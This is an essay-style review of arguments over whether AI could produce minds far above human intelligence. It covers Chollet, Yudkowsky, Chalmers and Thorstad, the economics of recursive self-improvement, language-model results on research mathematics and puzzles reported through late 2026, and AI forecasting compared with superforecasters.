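In his 2017 essay on the "impossibility" of an intelligence explosion, François Chollet argues that intelligence lies mainly in civilisation rather than in the individual brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay in a blog post.

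Chollet argues that every intelligence is specialised for its own situation. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and he points out that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. (He also relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which has little force in a world with regular patterns.)

Yudkowsky replies that some abilities are more general than others. He gives the example of three ways to predict coin tosses:

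- A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance works well for one particular biased coin.
- Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, so it can learn the bias of any coin.
- A person can also spot patterns. If the tosses so far are heads, tails, tails, repeated four times, Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 5/14, or about 36 per cent. A person will be almost sure that heads comes next.

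A human mind isn't perfectly general either, but it copes with places as different from its original environment as the Moon. As for the children, Yudkowsky notes that human vision also fails to develop properly without light in childhood, even though the design of the visual system isn't stored in the light. Evolution could rely on both light and company being there.

This answers the claim that a general mind is impossible, but Chollet could still be right that a new mind would need a lot of experience. Yudkowsky says that needing *some* experience doesn't mean needing decades of it. The amount probably varies by subject, since practice is quick in Go and slow in medicine.

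Chollet also argues that most human ability is stored in books, tools and institutions. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had none of these and could achieve little. He concludes that a superhuman AI would be one more contributor to civilisation, and no more able to build a better AI alone than any of us are.

According to Yudkowsky, this assumes that no single agent can get much further on a problem than a whole civilisation has. He thinks game programs refute that assumption, since AlphaGo Zero overtook all human knowledge of Go within days. He also cites Kasparov's victory over thousands of opponents as evidence that people combine their abilities poorly. The chess game is weak support, because the team nearly drew and Kasparov had help. AlphaGo Zero is a better example, but Go is unusually easy to practise and score. The program also depended on chips that a whole civilisation had learned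 to make.

This disagreement hardly affects the production premise, which can be true no matter who does the producing. Chollet writes that "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI". He rejects the intelligence explosion, the idea that the AI would then advance rapidly on its own.

His remark about exceptionally clever people is more relevant. He argues that if intelligence were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, but they don't. Barak agrees that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence, and cites William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult.

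Yudkowsky quotes Scott Aaronson, who answered with the names of von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. He argues that differences between people are too small for us to learn much from them. Nobody has a brain 100 times the normal size, or one with complex new parts. Suppose a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, which is too few for evolution to favour those genes. People therefore have much the same mental equipment. Even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate ever could.

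The chimpanzee example shows that Chollet can't infer a general limit from the limits of clever people, but it gives no positive reason to think a mind far above ours is possible. Sidis's life is evidence about what intelligence achieves in the world, while the premises are about what a mind can do.

### Hanson's deflation

Chollet argues that civilisation has been improving its own intelligence for a long time, and that its progress has been roughly linear. Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has grown exponentially, though he accepts that physics and mathematics have advanced fairly steadily in recent decades. Barak thinks scientific progress is accelerating, because science produces tools, such as computer simulations, that speed up further research.

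Robin Hanson agrees that society is already growing more intelligent, but thinks this makes Chalmers's thesis almost too easy to satisfy. He argues that, for most mental tasks, our civilisation is already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. If this growth continues, superintelligence will follow, so there is no need for a special argument about machines designing machines.

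Chalmers replies that rising IQ scores would take far too long to do this. Culture is more powerful, but even on Hanson's account it took about 100,000 years to produce a gap like the one between human and mouse. Hanson expects growth to speed up again. The number of foragers doubled about every 100,000 years and the number of farmers about every 1,000, while the modern economy doubles about every 15. This is a reason to take another speed-up seriously, though two jumps are not a strong basis for predicting a third.

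Chalmers's reply is about time, and the production premise has no deadline. Hanson's argument is therefore more compatible with the premise than it first appears, provided a civilisation counts as a mind. But if it does count, people have arguably already made a mind far above any unaided human's, and the premise is true but we learn nothing new from it. If it doesn't, the growth of civilisation doesn't show whether any single mind, or closely connected group, could think in ways we can't.

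### Gains that shrink

Both Hanson and Chalmers need growth to continue. In Chalmers's example of how it might not, the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5. After *n* generations, the simple sum of the gains is

20 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) per cent

which gives 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on. Each step covers half the remaining distance to 20, so the sum never reaches it. Compounding raises this limit only slightly.

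Gains can shrink without leading to a ceiling. Suppose the first generation gains 10 per cent and the *n*th gains 10/*n* per cent, so that the series runs 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5. It starts the same way as Chalmers's, but its total has no upper limit:

| Gain in each generation | Generations to double | Generations to reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 8 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | about 620 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
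| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | never | never |

In the middle case, minds a hundred times as intelligent as ours would be possible, but nobody could reach them by this method. Diminishing returns can therefore defeat the production premise in practice even if intelligence has no maximum. But this applies only to methods that work by small steps, and a new method might start a new series of improvements.

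Drew McDermott used the halving series to object to Chalmers that increases which keep shrinking will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument assumes a minimum gain in every generation, so McDermott has to show that this assumption is false. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to discover better methods, which would let them reach very different kinds of minds instead of only making small improvements to existing ones.

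A loop of improvement doesn't guarantee steady gains. Chalmers recounts a parody that a teacher put to him after a talk. A superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the brain would eventually limit any gains. Machine design may be different, but anyone who argues for an intelligence explosion has to show that it is.

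### The rising cost of ideas

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the ones left behind are deeper and warier. He argues that the difficulty comes from the pond, so machine researchers would face it too.

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a study that measured the effect in terms of research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research produces. For computer chips, it fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years. Thorstad adds the example of medicine, where every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s and less than one by the 2000s.

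But chips kept improving throughout, because companies paid for more and more research. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Rising costs are therefore a serious problem for an explosion, which needs progress to get faster, but they don't stop progress while somebody can pay for it. They would threaten the production premise only if they exceeded all available resources before anyone had made a mind far above ours. Machine researchers might postpone that point, since copying a program is much cheaper than training a scientist.

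Thorstad's other arguments also bear mainly on speed. One is that bottlenecks limit improvement. If a process takes 100 hours and engineers make 90 of them instantaneous, the remaining 10 hours still limit the process to ten times its old speed. Another is that rapid growth often levels off. In 1960 a well-known model of population growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but there are a little over 8 billion. He also complains that Chalmers defends steady gains with one example, Alan Turing, from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

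His argument about physical limits could weaken the premise that science can make minds far above the human, because some limits are permanent. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they can't keep shrinking. But this limits one way to improve computers, and better software or larger machines could still produce more capable minds.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in performance. For the games, the gains are linear when measured in Elo points, but every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten (counting a draw as half a win), so a program that gains points at a steady rate improves its odds exponentially. Thorstad's argument depends on using the right measure of intelligence,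 and neither Elo points nor the odds of winning is obviously that measure.

### Whether AI research feeds itself yet

Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not, even if machines could do all the research. They ask whether AI progress could keep getting faster with no increase in human researchers or computing power. Their basic model has three quantities:

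- ***A*** is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable AI system with half the computing.
- ***C*** is the capability of AI systems.
- **The rate of discovery** is how quickly *A* improves.

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if

*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

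where *a* is the direct effect of *A* on the rate of discovery, *b* is the effect of *C* on the rate of discovery, and *c* is the effect of *A* on *C*. The product *b* × *c* is the feedback loop: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so growth slows down. If AI became twice as useful in research, *b* would be 1, the total would be 1.2, and growth would speed up.

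For AI research to sustain its own progress, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent, according to a rough calculation from published data by Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since the launch of AI coding agents, based on reports of how much these help engineers, so AI research doesn't seem to have reached the threshold yet. They warn that the data and the model are very uncertain, and that the 9 per cent figure has been rising. It could stop rising if research runs short of human judgement, data or computers for experiments.

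AI is already progressing quickly, but speed alone doesn't show that the progress is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which more productive researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. In the same model, laboratories that share their improvements can together form a self-amplifying system even when none of them would be one alone.

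A total below the threshold is evidence against an explosion, but not against the production premise. With a total of 0.8, *A* grows without limit, though its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If growth started at 10 per cent a year and the elasticities stayed the same, *A* would reach 100 times its original level in about 76 years, compared with 46 years at a constant 10 per cent rate.

The production premise would be harder to defend if better algorithms stopped making AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues also consider that AI might get much better at improving AI without getting much better at anything else. Chalmers left open this gap between a capacity that improves itself and the capacities people care about. In that case, a long series of machines could become superb at designing their successors but remain worse than people at most other kinds of thinking.

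## Language models on research mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles

Mathematicians can often verify a proof they could never have found, so mathematics is one of the best places to look for machine thinking that goes beyond ours. Language models, programs that first learn to predict text, could do little research mathematics in mid-2025. By late November 2026 they had helped prove some of the most famous conjectures in the field.

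### Problems with known answers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, runs a set of tests called FrontierMath. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has 50 problems written by professional mathematicians, and they can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 per cent and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, solving all but one of the problems.

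The last score is for a revised set of problems, after Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7 in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Earlier models may have lost marks for right answers, so the rise in scores was probably less steep than it looks.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions, but there is no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25 per cent of those 28 problems and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI.

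Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a machine had gone beyond human thought, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, though probably no single mathematician could solve them all.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Open problems are a better test. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from these for their interest and difficulty. He included only conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

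Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports five models' results on 68 conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and the other four models solved none. One of Astra's solutions was a counterexample that cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other was a proof that cost $247 and took 16 hours.

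Epoch also ran Astra again with larger budgets. It solved three more problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in only one of three. Another 172 attempts, spread over most of the remaining problems, all failed.

Having to write proofs in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary research. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points, in an 18-page argument. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep result that nobody had written in Lean. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

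By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That month OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, and many of the solutions came from these. The increase from two to 17 shows that many of the problems Astra failed to solve could be solved with methods available two months later. It doesn't measure how much better the unreleased model is than Astra, because OpenAI's effort had no $300 limit.

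### What mathematicians have checked

OpenAI's best-known result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite within a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that the speed can become infinite.

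Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem, at a cost of millions of dollars. They finished in 88 hours, and Astra took another 17 to write the proof in Lean, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The proof covers a fluid pushed by an outside force, which the prize rules allow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had released AI-assisted results on related equations hours earlier. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished drafts, which OpenAI denies.

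The Lean version passes the checks. But according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a group led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found in October that the Lean code doesn't match the 166-page paper OpenAI published with it. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

On 26 October OpenAI announced more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. Five outside physicists accepted the proof after two weeks of study. They had confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. OpenAI had still not released those pages, according to Mint's *AI has proved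 that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with its model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the numbers at which the zeta function equals zero all lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, apart from some trivial cases. If they do, the count of prime numbers stays as close as possible to a known estimate.

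Alpöge published no ordinary paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it.
2. The code runs without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same file.
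3. The code proves that statement and not some similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, so an error is very unlikely, although no person has read the whole argument. On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team could fully check this result, because the team had not yet released a necessary data file.

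| Result | State of checking in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean proof accepted; the paper gives a different argument |
| Yang–Mills theory is sound | Lean proof accepted by five physicists; written proof unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof accepted by several checkers; no written proof published |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force | Not yet fully checkable |

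### What no human could have proved

No human was known to have solved these problems before the proofs appeared, but there is some evidence that people could have.

The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". In his view, the model did work that people had left undone because too few of them worked on the problem.

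A person may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis independently. Alessandro Masullo worked alone for almost 12 years on a proof, and his 900-page draft became public on the same day as Alpöge's. He used no AI and took a completely different approach. Brian Conrad, the Stanford mathematician who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the draft credible and without major gaps, according to a press report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Masullo says the draft isn't fit for submission. If other mathematicians confirm his proof, it will show that a person working alone could also prove the result behind the most famous machine proof so far.

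People can also follow some of the machine proofs. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and noted that human experts had worked through it. The grandmasters in Schut's study learned from AlphaZero in much the same way.

The full Riemann proof is the best candidate for a proof beyond human reach, because of its length. Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long for anyone to check, and that his work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 20 pages a day would take 34 years.

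But a proof can be long because nobody has tidied it up. The distances proof took about 67,000 lines of Lean per written page, while the Yang–Mills proof took about 870. At those rates, 17 million lines might correspond to about 250 pages or nearly 20,000. A mathematician could read 250 pages in a few months. Nobody will know how long the argument needs to be until people have worked through it.

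The scale of the work helps explain how the machines succeeded. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. If a token is three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to read them. This is the sort of advantage Bostrom calls speed and collective superintelligence, but it doesn't show that any agent had a thought a mathematician couldn't have had.

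The machines also had human help. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but the mathematician Steven Strogatz thinks Alpöge played a central part in telling it which ideas to explore. Alpöge and Claude did something mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years, and it's hard to say how much of it either could have done alone.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof has to give people understanding, so these results aren't really proofs. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't make the machines less capable. A mind that could reliably find truths in ways we could never understand would be a good example of a mind above ours. Deutsch claims that people can understand anything. His claim will gain support if mathematicians come to understand the Riemann proof, but if they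 still can't after decades of work, the proof will be a counterexample.

### Unfamiliar games and open-ended research

The same models look much less impressive on unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple interactive games from ARC Prize. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all the games, but when ARC Prize released them in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

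By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It did so with the standard "harness", the software that passes information between the model and the game, which ARC Prize uses to compare models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. So much of Astra's difficulty was in keeping track of what it had seen. People can play without a specially designed memory system, which is a reason to prefer the lower figure when comparing Astra with them, though the higher figure gives some reason to think the gap won't last.

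Either way, ARC-AGI-3 can't provide evidence of a mind above ours, because people already solve everything in it. It can only show that a machine is still worse than people at something. Astra still does worse than people on the standard harness, so it isn't yet at least as good as people at everything.

Open-ended research is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers by human researchers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

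There were only two cases, and the judges had their own answers to the questions, so they were well informed but not neutral. Both models are also older than the ones behind the autumn's proofs. Still, the agents could write programs and run experiments, where a computer can report whether the code works, but couldn't satisfy experts that the finished research was good, which no program can check.

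### Learning from human text

A common objection to the production premise is that a system trained on human writing can't exceed its sources. A language model learns to predict what people wrote, so a perfect one would presumably write as people do, with human knowledge and mistakes. On this view, more training can only make a model better at imitating people.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023). His example is a list in which each product of two primes comes before the primes. Whoever wrote "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97. To predict the second number from the first, a predictor has to factor 8,633, which is harder, and with very large primes it becomes practically impossible. The task of prediction therefore doesn't limit a model to the writer's ability. Yudkowsky accepted that language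 models won't succeed with large primes, and his example doesn't show that prediction alone has taken any model past people.

A model also learns from many authors, so it can combine an idea from one field with a method from another even if no single person knew both. This seems to explain some of the successes in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-open problems in August 2026. According to Scientific American, experts then complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

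The more important answer is that developers no longer train models only on human text. They add a second stage, in which the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, with some randomness, so that they differ.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward *r*, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. In a common version of the method, each attempt gets an "advantage", *r* − *r̄*, where *r̄* is the average reward for all the attempts.
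4. Training adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If 2 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.125, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. The training doesn't compare any attempt with what a person would have written, so a correct argument that no human has thought of gets the full reward. AlphaGo Zero similarly learned by playing against itself, without imitating human games.

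Small improvements in a model's accuracy on each step can greatly increase how often it completes a long proof. If a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it will complete the proof in about 1 per cent of its attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, the model will succeed in about 36 per cent. It can then practise on longer proofs that it would almost never have finished before.

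A serious weakness of the method is that the model learns nothing when all 16 attempts fail, because every reward and every advantage is then 0. The model has to succeed occasionally by chance before it can learn to succeed regularly. A critic could say that such training only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, using ideas it learned from people.

Results in mathematics make it hard to argue that imitation limits what models can achieve, but critics may be right about where the ideas come from. In August, Claude improved the known results on how many of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. According to TechSpot, the Oxford number theorist James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Judgements like his are the best evidence against the imitation objection, but so far there are only a few.

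The objection is much stronger where nobody can build a checker. No program can decide whether a research question is worth asking, whether a historical explanation is right, or whether a law will turn out well in thirty years. Developers can ask people to rate a model's answers, or train a second model to imitate those ratings, but the first model then learns to produce what the raters approve of. Training would penalise an insight that the raters couldn't recognise. Human judgement therefore limits this kind of training in a way it doesn't limit training in mathematics.

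Checking an answer doesn't always require knowing it beforehand, however. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes programs that can check proposed solutions to some unsolved problems. Experiments can also check answers in science, though usually far more slowly than Lean does.

### A proof that learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to have proved that nobody can create human-like intelligence by learning from data in any practical amount of time. They don't deny that thinking is a form of computation, or that a human-like program could exist.

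They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, with these assumptions:

- She can collect examples of how people behave in different situations, with no errors in the data.
- She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- She is looking for a program of limited length, and it only has to choose suitable behaviour noticeably more often than random guessing would.
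- A method is practical, or "tractable", only if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.
- No tractable method, even one that uses random choices, can solve every problem in a large class called NP. Nobody has proved this, but nearly all computer scientists believe it.

The proof works by showing that her task is at least as hard as another one that is already known to be hard:

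1. Take a source of examples, each of which pairs a question with a yes-or-no answer. Either some short program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that a tractable method for this task would give tractable methods for everything in NP.
3. Suppose the engineer did have a tractable method for learning human-like behaviour. Give it the examples, treating each question as a situation and each answer as what a person did.
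4. If a perfect short program exists, her method will find one that beats guessing. If none exists, it can't. Testing its output on new examples will show which is the case.
5. Her method would therefore solve the hard task, and with it everything in NP. By assumption that is impossible, so she has no such method.

Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024), replies that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The examples in the hard task can follow any pattern, including patterns that nobody's behaviour would ever follow. The proof shows that no tractable method can learn every such pattern, but the engineer only needs one that learns from human behaviour, and a method could do that well while failing on the other patterns.

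Guerzhoy describes two barriers to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to determine which patterns count. It would also have to account for the fact that any real learning system learns some patterns more easily than others, and show that human behaviour isn't among the easy ones.

His reply seems decisive against the proof as it stands. If we treat the questions as images and the answers as letters, we could use the same reasoning to show that machines can't learn to read handwriting. Machines learned to do that decades ago, because real handwriting is far more regular than the worst case. Critics who rely on the No Free Lunch theorem make a similar mistake.

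Guerzhoy has shown only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved human-like behaviour too hard to learn, which leaves open whether it is easy. No single language model can refute them either, since their theorem is about how quickly the computation required grows as situations become more complex. OpenAI said in October that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain hard problems take to solve. If the claim is right, some of those problems are easier than people thought, but they could still be intractable, so the result probably isn't relevant here.

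Even a repaired proof would be limited evidence against the production premise, because it would apply to learning human behaviour from examples of that behaviour, and a mind above ours needn't behave like a human. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, and training against a proof checker rewards correct proofs whether or not they look like human ones.

### Whether the method can be extended

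In mathematics, training against checkable answers looks like an extendible method in Chalmers's sense, because it is easy to improve. Developers can start with a stronger model, give it more computing power or set it harder problems. They are also unlikely to run out of problems, because a computer can generate new statements to prove. Most importantly, the checker still works when the proofs become too long for anyone to read, as it did with 17 million lines.

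The AI companies haven't published full details of how they trained their latest models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from this method. The method could also stall on problems where no attempt ever succeeds. In September, OpenAI tried its model on every open Millennium problem. It used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, but didn't announce another Millennium solution at the time. Witten thinks the second half of the Yang–Mills problem is "pretty far off", because it has no earlier work like Balaban's to build on.

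The case for intelligence in general depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. Chalmers left the same question open. Astra's rapid progress at ARC Prize's games suggests that some skill carries over, while the rejected research papers suggest that it carries over unevenly. If it doesn't carry over far enough, developers would need a way to check answers in each new field before they could use the method there.

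## Forecasting and persuasion: are humans already near the limit?

Some critics accept that machines can far surpass people in games and calculation, but think people already perform close to the limit on most important tasks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In their view, the main human limitation is speed, which explains why a chess player with a computer can hardly improve on its moves. They argue that most work doesn't require fast reactions or long calculations, and where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow tool for the part that needs speed.

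Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to surpass people by a wide margin at "relatively few" real-world tasks. At many others, they think most of the remaining mistakes are "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the world and not from any weakness in the forecaster or planner. They give two examples, with a prediction for each:

- AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They think this is especially true of humans who work in teams and have "simple automated tools".
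- The same is true of "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

They admit that the predictions need to be more precise. For instance, it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings such as limited patience.

### The best possible forecast

Chance really does limit forecasters, since no mind can reliably predict a fair coin. The effect is easy to see in the Brier score, the usual measure of a forecast. For one yes-or-no event, it is

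(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 will score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so her expected score is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

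A forecaster who says 0.6 expects

0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a "proper" scoring rule, which means, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) explains, that forecasting the true probability gets the best expected score. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is the same for every forecaster, so nobody can expect a score below 0.21 on an event with a 70% chance. The second term depends on skill, and because it is a square, it shrinks quickly as forecasts improve. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score, and an error of five adds only 0.0025. If trained forecasters are usually within a few points of the true chance, even a perfect forecaster would hardly beat them.

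The example hides an assumption, however, which is that 0.7 is the best anyone could say. Imagine a hundred votes in various parliaments, each of which seems to have a 0.7 chance of passing to someone who follows the news. A forecaster who had read every member's past speeches might see that half of the votes have a 0.95 chance and the other half 0.45. The average is still 0.7, but her expected score is

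½ × (0.95 × 0.05) + ½ × (0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 0.148,

well below the supposed minimum of 0.21. So error that one forecaster can't reduce may be plain ignorance from another's point of view. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that people can't tell how random the world is from a position of limited understanding.

This doesn't prove that the extra information always exists. Some elections may depend on events that nobody could have foreseen on the day of the forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* concedes that there is a limit and that forecasting is a well-chosen example, but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It argues that people in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters. Since then, researchers have found individuals who do better, and better ways to combine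 their forecasts.

People differ greatly in how well they forecast. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that "superforecasters", the people with the best records, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far below the limit, but superforecasters might be near it.

### AI forecasters against people

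ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions that nobody can answer yet. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model (lower is better). The public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd place, from second a year earlier, when it ranked ahead of every model.

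In July 2026 the institute that runs ForecastBench announced that several AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The best system, from Cassi AI, uses several language models and searches for recent news. It ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. Many of these questions concern one-off events.

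Superforecasters last made predictions for this test in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI is being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute mentions the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

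Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared people and programs on the same questions at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes four such contests, held between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. A team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best programs in all four, and three of the wins are unlikely to be due to chance. These contests are the closest match to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, in which they stress teams of trained people, but the programs are now more than a year old.

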